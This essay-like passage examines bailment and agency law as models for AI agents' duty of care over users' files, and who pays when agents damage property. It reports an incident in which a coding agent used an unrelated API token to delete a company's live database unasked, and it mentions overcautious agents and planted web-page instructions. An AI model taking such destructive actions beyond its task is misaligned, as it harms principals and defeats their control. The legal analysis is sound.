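Here a higher λ has a clear purpose, because it stops the agent from counting a dollar to the provider the same as a dollar to the owner. With λ at 5, the agent goes ahead only if the provider's gain is more than five times the owner's expected loss. That loss is $0.50, so a gain of $5 is enough. If the data were worth only $17, the provider would gain $2 after paying for the copy. An agent with λ at 1 would still run the experiment (2 − 0.5 = 1.5), but one with λ at 5 would not (2 − 2.5 = −0.5).

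*Delegation Rights* (2026) offers an economic reason for the extra weight. In its model of bargaining over AI agents that operate users' accounts, the agent's side gets only a fraction of the benefit from reducing risk, so it invests too little in safety unless liability rules, certification or payments between the parties make up the difference.

For example, a provider might expect to bear a fifth of its users' losses because most users never complain. It would then choose precautions as if λ were 0.2. Multiplying the losses it bears by 5 would bring the effective weight back to 1. On this view, the extra weight corrects a bad incentive without making the agent unusually cautious. The same correction would make sense for any assistant, free or paid, whose provider bears only part of the loss. But a provider that gains from a low λ is unlikely to raise it, so somebody else would have to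 require the higher value and check that the provider uses it.

The provider could instead pay for any loss, however careful its agent was. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Responsibilities of a Shomer Sakhar* suggests seeing the borrower in Jewish law this way, as insuring the owner in return for free use of the goods. The provider would then weigh its own gain against the whole loss, and a λ of 1 would be enough. The main exception is anything money can't replace. A user who lends a computer for an experiment might accept $5,000 for lost spreadsheets but not for the only photos of a dead parent.

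### What attitude to risk does an agent owe its user?

A high λ gives expected damage more weight, but it doesn't make the agent risk-averse. A risk-averse person would rather lose $50 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $5,000. The formula treats the two as equal, whatever λ is. A high λ can also make the agent turn down a guaranteed profit. With λ at 5, it would refuse to earn its principal $20 if doing so were certain to cause $5 of property damage, because 20 − (5 × 5) is negative. A trainer who mainly wants to prevent rare disasters therefore needs something other than a high λ.

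Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, ask what attitude to risk an agent should have when it acts for somebody else. The agent could be a proxy that copies its user's attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool whose developer sets a menu of attitudes for the user to choose from, much as savers choose between investment portfolios. In their example from the broker Charles Schwab, a hypothetical $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The worst loss in that period was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. Which portfolio suits a saver depends on the saver's needs and tolerance for risk, not on whether the adviser charged a fee.

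Often the developer doesn't know what the user would want. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people who decide for someone else should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues relay her example of a carpool driver whose car has broken seat belts in the back. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late.

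Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An overcautious financial adviser can leave a client much poorer, and the agent with λ at 20 never does any work. Still, if Buchak is right, an agent that tidies a stranger's files should be cautious by default, whereas classical bailment law would require only slight care if the agent were helping as a favour.

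Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk depends on whether the agent acts for its individual user or for the people who control many agents at once. In her example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, which seems reasonable for a single decision. But caution looks like a mistake to somebody programming the centre for 100 such decisions, because gambling every time would save 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

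A provider is in a similar position to the programmer of the rescue centre. Because it deals with millions of folders, it can treat one destroyed archive as an acceptable loss. But a principal who loses their only archive gets nothing from the tidy folders of 9,999 other people. Unless the provider compensates that principal, it seems fairer to set the agent's caution from the principal's point of view.

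Some models already vary their caution according to who benefits. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of a larger number. They told the models that the tokens were for a person, another AI or the model itself. Five of the nine varied their choices by recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for another AI or themselves. Kimi K3 gave up the gamble 1.82 tokens sooner for a person than for itself, and Claude Opus 5 gave it up 1.10 tokens sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

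This is nearly the reverse of the classical tiers, in which a holder who acts only for the owner owes the least care. But the comparison is loose, because whoever stood to gain in the experiment also stood to lose, whereas a borrower gains from goods that somebody else may lose. Mikaelson and colleagues also didn't test whether the models were more careful for people who paid.

In a separate test with dollar bets, several models became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a bet's expected value to avoid the risk when that value was $10, and about 15% when it was $10 million. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from zero to about 8%. So at least some models take more care when they are told that more money is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that betting choices may not predict what an agent does in a real task.

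They also found that many of the newest models treat a risky choice as a calculation, and that details such as legal constraints have surprisingly little effect on what they choose. Telling such a model that it owes "great care" might therefore have little effect on its choices.

A provider could let principals set λ themselves, but they may not be good at it. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent using people's written descriptions of their preferences with one using their choices. About three-quarters of people communicated their preferences at least as well through their choices as through their descriptions. When participants had to pick one agent to decide for them, only 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly better than guessing. A provider might therefore learn more from whether a principal has paid for backups than from a slider from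 "slight" to "great".

### Other uses for the legal rules

The tiers might work better as thresholds for asking permission. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask a person for feedback, instead of directly penalizing it. Many people would probably like that. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults and found a preference for letting AI do much of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

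*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) has a rule that could serve as such a threshold. An agent may act only if it meets three conditions:

1. The expected loss is within a set limit.
2. Acting has no higher an expected cost than holding back.
3. The chance of a loss bigger than the first limit is small enough.

Suppose the first limit is $5, stopping to ask costs the principal $1 of attention, and the largest acceptable chance of a bigger loss is 0.1%. Without a copy, the agent in the main example has to ask, because the expected loss is $50. With a copy, the expected loss is 50 cents and the chance of losing the files is 0.01%, so it may act. A trainer who wanted great care could reduce the acceptable chance to 0.001%, and the agent would ask even with a copy. The third condition guards against rare disasters, which λ alone can't do. If the trainer makes the agent too cautious,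 the principal has to answer an unnecessary question but can still get the work done.

Following the four keepers of Jewish law, a trainer could instead make the penalty depend on how the loss happened. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has been negligent. If an outsider plants instructions in a web page and gets the agent to send him a file, that is more like theft. A disk failure while the agent is editing is an accident. It makes sense to penalise a model for the first, and usually for the second, since it can learn to resist such tricks. Penalising it for the disk failure would mostly teach it to avoid editing files. The provider could still compensate the owner for that loss, as a borrower would have to. Recording each cause separately lets the trainer use different rules for training the model and billing the provider.

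Permission, by contrast, shouldn't depend on a weight. Lindner and colleagues note that at the right value of λ, a penalized agent behaves as if it had to obey a fixed limit. But that value depends on the reward. Suppose a principal has told an agent to keep out of a folder of private letters, and the trainer counts going in as $10 of harm. With λ at 5, the penalty is 50 points. The agent stays out if the letters would help it earn $20, and goes in if they would help it earn $60. A borrower who rides a horse north against the owner's terms is liable however profitable his errand was. Blocking the agent's access to the folder would come closest to that rule.

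### Four acts on three scales

The next table applies the tiers, an impact measure and the reversibility classes to four everyday acts. The impact measure is the basic form of relative reachability.

| Act | Tiers of care | Impact measure | Reversibility class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a temporary file | Hardly any precautions in any tier, because the file is worth so little | High if the agent can't recreate the file | R4 if nobody can recover or recreate it |
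| Overwriting notes that have a backup | Ordinary care may allow relying on the backup; great care may mean testing it first | Low if the agent can restore the notes, high if only the principal can | R1 if the principal can restore them exactly and without help |
| Sending an email to an outsider | Depends on the contents, but sending it to the wrong person creates liability in every tier | A permanent change, with much the same score for any recipient | R4 |
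| Deleting an only copy | Precautions in proportion to its value, though slight care may excuse a failure to check | High, and the same as for the temporary file | R4 |

Of the three, only the tiers clearly separate the temporary file from the only copy of something valuable. They do so because a prudent person takes more care over valuable things in every tier, regardless of who benefits. A trainer could therefore borrow the attention to value from bailment law and leave out the grading by benefit. That would amount to penalising the expected loss with λ set to 1.

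The trainer would still need to know what each file is worth and how likely a permanent loss is. The reversibility classes help with the likelihood, because software can check whether a backup exists. Suppose overwriting notes worth $5,000 has a 1% chance of ruining them. The expected loss is $50 without a backup and 50 cents with a backup that fails one time in 100. To estimate the value, the agent has to rely on its principal, or on clues such as how recently somebody opened the file.

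Neither the email's impact score nor its R4 label depends on whether the principal asked for the email. Such a request does matter in bailment law, since a bailee who delivers goods as directed has done his job.

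## Is an AI agent, or the company behind it, a bailee?

A trainer can borrow ideas from bailment law even if no bailment exists, but a principal can claim compensation under that law only if one does. A provider that is a bailee has to explain the loss of a file and is liable for departing from the owner's terms even if it was careful. If it isn't a bailee, the principal usually has to prove carelessness or rely on the contract. Most providers of today's AI agents are probably not bailees of what their agents work on, because they never take possession of it. The clear exceptions are companies that take away a physical object. A company that keeps a principal's only copy of a file on its own computers is a more doubtful case.

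### Who has possession?

The AI system can't be the bailee because it is not a legal person, so any bailee must be one of the people or companies involved with it. Cheong, Hua and colleagues note in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the user has no contract with most of the companies that train the model, run it, build an agent around it or supply its tools.

A missing contract matters less in bailment, since even a stranger who finds a watch can be its bailee. But a bailee must have possession, so a company that only trained the model and never holds the principal's belongings isn't one. With OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers, the owner may be the only candidate left.

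Possession requires physical control and the intention to exercise it (Dickerson, 1988, *Bailor Beware*). The intention can be hard to determine when one thing contains another. *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (Newman and Smith, 2024) describes a salesperson who leaves a car at an indoor garage with a bag of samples in the boot. The garage takes possession of the car, but not of the bag unless somebody tells its staff about it. The law is not consistent here, because a person can possess a closed bag and its contents without knowing what they are. A provider that accepted a folder of lecture notes might argue that it never took possession of the unpublished novel inside.

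### The butler and the silver

A person can handle goods without possessing them. According to *Bailment and the Deposit for Safe-Keeping* (1964), an employer who gives a servant something to deal with at work does not transfer possession. The servant has only custody, so there is no bailment. Lawyers applied the same rule to a guest drinking from an innkeeper's cup.

The distinction once decided who was a thief, because theft meant taking goods out of another person's possession. A butler who ran off with the silver was a thief because it was still in his employer's possession. A bailee who kept the silver already possessed it, so for centuries he was usually not guilty of theft.

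A coding agent on its principal's laptop is more like the butler. The principal keeps the laptop and can stop the agent at any time. The model may run on the provider's servers and receive copies of the text it reads, but the original files stay on the laptop's disk. The agent can destroy those files, as Craig's agent destroyed 48,000, even though the provider never possessed them.

A Dot has its own cloud computer, which its provider controls, so the provider holds any files that a principal uploads there. But a Dot also works through connected accounts. The principal's emails stay on the mail company's servers, and the Dot's provider has only a means of access, like a cleaner with a key to the house. Suppose a principal asks a Dot to copy tax receipts from old emails to that computer and sort them. The Dot could delete either the copies or the original emails, but its provider held only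 the copies.

Money in a bank account isn't held under a bailment. When a customer deposits $100 in cash, the bank owns the notes and owes the customer a debt, so the customer has no right to get the same notes back. An agent that pays the wrong person from the account therefore misuses its authority over the account, but it doesn't lose bailed goods.

Household robots can physically handle belongings, but that usually doesn't make the company behind them a bailee. If a family owns a robot that picks up a wine glass, the glass remains in the family's possession, just as it does in a dishwasher. The robot's maker might be liable for a defective product, but it isn't a bailee of the glass. If the family rents the robot, the family becomes a bailee of the company's robot. The company would become a bailee of the family's belongings if it took them away, for example to wash clothes at its own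 laundry, whether a person or a robot did the work there.

### Can a bailee hold a file?

*The New Bailments* (D'Onfro, 2022) makes the strongest case for bailment of files. People who once kept photographs in scrapbooks now leave them with Apple, and businesses have moved documents from filing cabinets to Amazon's servers. D'Onfro argues that these customers still expect the company to keep their property reasonably safe. If the property were physical, the company would be a bailee, and it could adjust its duty of care by contract but couldn't abolish it.

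D'Onfro collected 58 cloud-storage contracts and found that most disclaim all liability for lost data. If cloud storage is a bailment, courts should refuse to enforce some of those terms, or enforce them only after examining the facts. Courts have had few chances to consider this because, according to D'Onfro, customers now sue less often, more disputes go to private arbitration, and companies increasingly rely on contracts.

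*Data Property* (Grimmelmann and Mulligan, 2023) also treats cloud storage as bailment and works out the duties involved. The company would return data by letting the customer copy it, and wouldn't have to store it forever. Since copying is cheap and computers fail, customers might have to keep their own copies, and companies might have to keep extra backups.

They also distinguish the data from the file that contains it. Suppose a hacker downloads a video, uploads an identical copy and deletes the original. The owner has lost a file but still has everything that mattered. By the same reasoning, Claude destroyed copies of Baude's notes but not the notes themselves, because Dropbox still had them.

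Newman replies that the rules of possession stop making sense for files, which people can use without exclusive control, and the article with Smith explains why. Someone who borrows a car controls where it is parked at night and who may drive it, so Newman and Smith call the borrower its gatekeeper. The law can therefore hold the borrower responsible for the car without a detailed contract.

Someone who holds one copy of a file doesn't necessarily control access to it, because other people may have copies too. The holder can't tell from the copy whether it is a spare or the last one, and so can't tell how much depends on it. The owner could explain, but then the two are already in contact and can deal with the matter by contract.

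Newman and Smith would extend conversion to files only cautiously, if at all. They suggest it might cover a person who deletes what he knows is the only copy. Under that rule, deleting Craig's files would probably not be conversion, because the agent mistook them for part of an old copy. Justice Field's stricter approach to physical property would suggest that it was conversion. Craig might still have a claim for carelessness under either approach.

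Newman's objection is stronger for a company that only stores files than for an agent that changes them. Many people synchronise a folder between a laptop, a phone and a cloud account, so an agent that deletes a file in one place may delete it from all three. The agent therefore controls several copies at once, and it can often check whether a backup exists. But it is rarely the only one that could have deleted the file, because the principal usually has the same access, and colleagues and other programs may too.

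Newman therefore seems right that most principals don't hand over possession of their files. Still, leaving everything to the contract is unattractive, because the company writes it and most of D'Onfro's contracts exclude liability for the loss customers fear. A legislature could require companies to take reasonable care of customers' data without deciding whether anyone possesses it.

### What courts have decided

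The closest case to an AI agent's mistake is the Idaho Supreme Court's *Bridge Tower Dental, P.A. v. Meridian Computer Center, Inc.* (2012). A dental practice kept identical copies of its patient records on two hard drives. When one began to fail, the practice's consultant took the server to a repair shop. The shop's owner installed a blank drive and meant to copy the records onto it, but he confused the two drives and copied the blank one over the records. The practice had no other copy because it had outgrown its backup tapes and put off buying a replacement for about $1,000 to $1,200.

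The jury sided with the shop, but the Supreme Court reversed. The shop argued that computer repairers don't normally back up customers' data. The court accepted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because a shop with no duty to back up data can still have a duty not to destroy it. The court also held that in Idaho the burden of disproving negligence stays with the bailee throughout the case. An earlier appeals court had moved that burden back to the owner once the bailee produced enough evidence.

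The court said that the bailment covered the data as well as the machine. But the shop had the server on its premises, and both sides agreed that there was a bailment, so the decision doesn't settle what happens when an agent overwrites the same records remotely. Grimmelmann and Mulligan also cite *DW Data, Inc. v. C. Coakley Relocation Systems*, in which a court awarded the replacement cost of lost servers and their software. There too, the bailee had taken charge of physical computers.

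Owners can sometimes sue over lost files without a bailment. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), an insurance company ended its contract with an agent, took back the computers it had leased to him and cut off his access to his personal emails and customer data. New York's highest court allowed him to sue for conversion of the data, even though he didn't own the computers. Grimmelmann and Mulligan think his claim would have been much weaker if he had kept copies at home.

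Customers have had less success after data breaches. Intruders stole personal information from Sony's gaming network in 2011, and Anthony Battaglia, a federal judge in California, dismissed the users' bailment claim. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that the users admitted criminals had taken the data and did not allege that Sony was involved. *Sony Network Data Breach Class Action Suffers Setback* also stresses a third party's intervening act.

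That reasoning is odd as bailment law, because a bailee can be liable for a theft that its carelessness made possible. In *Preston v. Prather*, the Chicago bankers were liable for bonds they had not stolen. The users did accuse Sony of carelessness, alleging in the related case *Detert et al v. Sony Computer Entertainment America LLC et al* (S.D. Cal. 2012) that a Sony executive had admitted that the network was not secure and that the attack used a known vulnerability.

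Ropes & Gray's *Recent California Decision Demonstrates Challenges Faced by Plaintiffs in Data Breach Litigation* (2013) reports that the judge in a case against the games company Blizzard raised a more basic problem, observing that no court had treated personal information as a chattel, meaning a movable physical thing, that an owner could bail. However, the customers in these breaches still had their details and had lost only control over who knew them. The rulings are therefore more relevant to an agent that leaks a medical letter than to one that deletes a manuscript.

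English law is less favourable to bailment of files. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a company that managed a magazine publisher's subscriber database claimed a right to keep the database until the publisher paid. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that a mechanic has such a right over a customer's car, but that it depends on possession. The Court of Appeal held that a company can control electronic information but can't possess it. Bailment also depends on possession, so the company couldn't easily be the database's bailee either. Pinsent Masons notes that the judges saw benefits in extending the law to keep up with technology but declined to do so.

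The UK's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removes a different obstacle. English law traditionally sorted personal property into physical things and rights that the owner enforces by suing, such as debts. Under the Act, a digital thing can be property even if it is neither. But the Act doesn't list the digital things that qualify or make them capable of possession, so an English court could now hold that a file is property and still find that nobody had bailed it.

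*Property Rights in Virtual Things*, by Michels and Millard, proposes that English courts go further and protect control of files much as they protect possession of goods. It would also adapt the rules on involuntary bailment, which apply when someone ends up holding goods they never agreed to take. In the United States, ALEC's *Common Law Privacy and Consumer Protection Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare that bailments of information exist. The bill covers emails, health records and documents that people entrust to service providers.

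### Agency law as the alternative

Agency law avoids the problem of possession because a person can act for somebody else without holding their property. A lawyer who negotiates a lease is an agent but not a bailee, while an auctioneer who holds a painting and sells it for its owner is both. If an AI agent sends emails, makes payments and changes files on other companies' servers, agency law covers much more of its work than bailment does.

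Under section 8.08 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an agent owes the care that agents normally take in similar circumstances, though the parties can agree to change this. Cheong and colleagues explain that the test is objective, so an agent who honestly tried hard can still fall short of what a reasonable agent in the same role would have done.

Section 8.08 has no separate standard for unpaid agents, so the lack of pay can matter only as one of the circumstances. The previous Restatement, from 1958, had a separate rule that required unpaid agents to use the care that people owe when they do similar favours for others. Agency law has moved away from grading care by payment, as bailment law has in India, England and some American states.

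Under Section 8.12, an agent must not make the principal's property look like the agent's own or mix it with anyone else's, and must keep accounts of what comes in and goes out. The section covers money, which bailment does not. Suppose a provider's shopping agents serve 1,000 people from one pooled account, and a shop refunds $20 without naming the customer. To return the money to the right person, the provider needs a separate balance for each customer and a record of each order, however careful its agents are.

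It is again hard to identify the person who owes these duties. Software can't agree to act for anyone, and a provider may say that it only supplies a tool.

Scholars who want to use agency law for AI therefore tend to borrow its questions without applying all its rules. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Agency law helps identify what the instruction leaves open, such as which methods the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may pass work to other agents. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act very fast and on a huge scale, and whose decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and settle who is liable.

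In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. They treat the law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and leave engineers to work out how to meet it. One way is to build limits into the interface through which one program sends requests to another. A pizza chain's interface could refuse an order for a thousand pizzas, whatever led the agent to place it. Desai and Riedl also want agents to be trained in the duty of loyalty, which they find missing from computer scientists' theory of agents, and to explain their actions so that users can reverse mistakes.

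Cheong and colleagues think the fit is poor even as a standard of care. Courts can judge a surgeon or a broker because licensing exams, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases have established what competent people do. AI agents have benchmarks, but a court can't infer from a high score how carefully an agent should behave with a particular person's files. The worst failures also look unlike a competent human's mistakes. Cheong and colleagues cite an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

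This objection is weaker when the question is what the provider should have done. The Idaho court decided that wiping the wrong drive was negligent without needing a professional code for computer repairers, and it didn't accept the repairers' own custom as an excuse. A court could similarly ask whether a careful company would have let an agent empty a folder without checking for links to other folders. The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem in closer cases, such as deciding how long an agent should search for a backup before overwriting a file.

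### From true bailment to mere resemblance

The table orders some common arrangements by how close they come to a bailment between the principal and the provider.

| Arrangement | Who holds the property | Closest legal relation |
|---|---|---|
| A company takes away a violin or a server for an AI system to repair | The company | True bailment |
| A principal uploads the only copy of a file to an agent's cloud computer | The provider | Possible bailment, if the court accepts that a file can be bailed |
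| An agent logs in to a principal's mail or storage account | The mail or storage company | Agency; any bailment is with the mail or storage company |
| A coding agent works on the principal's laptop | The principal | Like a servant's custody |
| A family's own robot washes its glasses | The family | Use of a tool |
| An agent pays bills from a bank account | Nobody holds particular notes for the principal; the bank owes a debt | Agency, with a duty to keep accounts |

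In the second case, the provider's position is stronger if the principal kept another copy of the files, because the provider then controls only one copy. It is weaker if the provider invited the principal to move files there for safekeeping, since that shows an intention to take charge of them.

Baude's case probably belongs in the third or fourth row, depending on how Claude accessed his files. Either way, Anthropic would not be a bailee of the syllabus. Dropbox came closer to being one, because it kept the earlier versions and gave them back.

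## Who pays when an agent damages its principal's property?

The principal usually pays. Most providers are not bailees of what their agents handle, so a principal seeking compensation must rely on a contract, negligence law or product liability. Providers' standard contracts limit compensation to a few months' fees or $100. Negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, and the EU's new product-liability rules cover deleted data only if nobody used it for work. The deletion of a company's database in April 2026 is a good test of these rules because four companies could have prevented it.

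### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

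The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands to an online service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting storage. The agent sent a single request, and the deletion took nine seconds.

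Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but Crane says the rules it admitted breaking match Cursor's published instructions and his own.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

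Crane had the data back by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it about 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. The agent had deleted the backups stored with the database, but Railway kept others offsite. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

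The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carries full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, this token allowed far more than its job required. Press reports also contain mistakes. Leib wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. In *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, Salangsang (2026) writes that the three-month-old backup was lost too, but Crane had used it to get his customers running again.

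### Who could have prevented it?

| Party | What it could have done | What made this harder |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the principal | Keep a copy of the database with another company and use a token with fewer permissions | Crane didn't know that the token could delete data |
| Cursor, the agent product | Block deletions of live data until a person approves them | The deletion was a web request, which is harder to recognise than a command to delete a folder |
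| Anthropic, the model developer | Train Claude more thoroughly to check what a deletion will affect | A trained habit sometimes fails |
| Railway, the host | Delay deletions so that customers can cancel them | Customers' automatic scripts expect Railway to carry out commands at once |

Railway could probably have prevented the loss at the lowest cost. It already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its website, but deletion requests from programs took effect immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to those requests and to the backups. Had the delay applied earlier, PocketOS would have lost little more than the time it took to notice and cancel the agent's mistaken deletion.

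Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply, is generally the developer of the AI system. The PocketOS case doesn't fit this claim very well. But Railway's delay protects only Railway's customers, while a more careful Claude would protect people wherever they keep their files. A second copy at another company would also have protected PocketOS against a fire or bankruptcy at Railway.

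Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. He points out that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to stop agents from changing anything until the user approves. He also argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so limits have to be built into the tokens and the services that receive an agent's commands. His argument is persuasive, but it also counts against PocketOS, which had relied on such instructions and on a single host.

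### What the contracts pay

Cursor's *Terms of Service* offer the product "as is" and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, though larger customers may have negotiated a separate agreement that replaces these terms. The terms still name Anysphere as Cursor's maker, although Satter (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack 7 Companies*, describes Cursor as SpaceX's. Anthropic has separate terms for individuals (*Consumer Terms of Service*, 2025) and businesses (*Commercial Terms of Service*). ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces OpenAI's limit on liability.

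| Terms | The most a customer can recover | Also in the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user bears the risk of code that runs automatically |
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | The user is responsible for all of Claude's actions |
| Anthropic, businesses | Twelve months' fees | No compensation for lost data |
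| OpenAI | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No compensation for lost data |

Under Anthropic's terms for individuals, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $120, and a free user $100. In a sense, this duty is graded by payment, but six months of payments raise the limit by only $20. If Claude destroyed a folder worth $5,000, the subscriber's $120 would cover 2.4% of the loss. The business terms have no $100 minimum, so a company that had spent $60 in the past year could recover at most $60. This limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent or sold a defective product.

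In its terms for individuals, Anthropic also warns that Claude's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" and requires users to cover its losses from claims connected with their use of the service. Suppose Claude is tidying a shared drive for a subscriber and deletes a friend's manuscript. If the friend sued Anthropic, the company could ask the subscriber to pay its legal costs, and the $120 limit would not apply to that payment.

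Cursor's clause on automatic code execution would probably matter in a dispute with PocketOS. A user who turns on automatic execution accepts "all risks", including data loss, and is responsible for safeguards. Crane doesn't say whether he had turned on automatic execution, but he doesn't mention approving the deletion either. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Cursor had already widened its terms in June 2025, adding that users bear all the risks of relying on its AI's suggestions.

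There is a reasonable case for some limit on a provider's liability. A provider that charges everyone $20 a month doesn't know whether a folder contains recipes or a company's only customer records. If it had to pay for every loss in full, the people with recipes would pay higher prices to cover the company's losses. The principal usually knows what the files are worth and can buy better backups. But the provider knows far more about how often its agent makes mistakes, and a very low limit gives it little financial reason to reduce them.

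### When courts refuse to apply a limit

These limits apply only as far as the law allows. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court considered claims against a fire-alarm company whose dispatcher had failed to act on signals from a burning building. The company's contract excluded liability and, failing that, capped it at a small sum. The court held that neither clause would protect the company if it had been grossly negligent, which the court described as reckless disregard for the rights of others. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2007 to a release a parent had signed for a city's summer camp.

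How much a paying customer recovers can also depend on the distinction between ordinary and gross negligence, which bailment law uses for unpaid keepers. A customer who would get $120 for a provider's ordinary negligence may get the full $5,000 if the provider was grossly negligent. Critics have long complained that nobody can tell the two apart, and here that uncertainty could cost either side thousands of dollars.

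PocketOS might have got past the limit by showing gross negligence. A company might be grossly negligent if it knew its agent often deleted live databases and sold it without any safeguard, but one deletion doesn't establish that. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor. These could help, though a court would need to know how common they were and what Cursor did about them.

Consumers have more protection in some countries. Section 46 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives them a remedy if digital content damages their device or their other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it. Unfair contract terms don't bind consumers. An agent that wipes a home directory seems close to what Parliament had in mind, but a court might class an agent that runs in the cloud as a service, which has separate rules. D'Onfro's proposal to treat cloud storage as bailment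 would give courts another reason to refuse to enforce unfair terms, but few principals of AI agents could rely on it.

### Negligence and lost business

In a negligence claim over PocketOS, a court would judge whether the companies took reasonable care. It could ask how Anthropic tested Claude, how Cursor checked commands and why Railway's delay didn't cover requests from programs. Learned Hand's formula would help the court assess each company's care.

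Railway had already built the delay for its website, so a court could see that it was feasible. Showing that Anthropic was careless is much harder. Herbosch explains that a harmful mistake may come from poor development, or it may be an error that even a very good system occasionally makes. A claimant would need evidence about the training, and Anthropic holds that evidence.

In many US states, the economic-loss rule is a further obstacle. It generally prevents people from recovering in negligence for a purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage. The car-rental companies that lost bookings presumably had no contract with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, so they weren't bound by the limits in those three companies' terms. But they mostly lost time and business, and the rule would probably bar claims for that. The usual justification for the rule is that claims could otherwise be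 endless. When one booking goes missing, the rental company can lose a fee, the driver may have to pay for a hotel room, and the driver's employer may miss a meeting.

PocketOS itself lost data, and courts disagree, mainly in insurance cases, on whether that is property damage. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that a company had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped its computers' programming. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data is not tangible property. PocketOS would have the further problem that its data was recovered, so its remaining loss was mainly the cost of a weekend's disruption.

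*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's Assembly Bill 316, which became law in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. Anthropic and Cursor therefore couldn't avoid liability in California merely by calling the agent rogue, and neither could PocketOS if a car-rental company sued it. The law might not stop Railway from blaming a "rogue customer AI", as Cooper did, because the AI was its customer's. The law also allows other defences, including the argument that somebody else was partly at fault.

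### Defective software

Product liability could avoid some of these problems, because it focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. In the United States, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc in one car. For a design defect, the victim usually has to show that a safer design was reasonably available. Herbosch expects courts to treat most AI mistakes as design defects, because they come from training. Victims would then face much of the same difficulty as in proving negligence. He suggests treating poor training data more like a manufacturing defect and applying strict liability. This would help PocketOS only if bad data had caused the deletion, which nobody has shown.

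The EU is about to make such claims easier for individuals. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, it expressly covers the destruction or corruption of data. Companies can't exclude or limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim.

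The victim must show that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These powers bring the law closer to the bailment rule that the holder must explain a loss.

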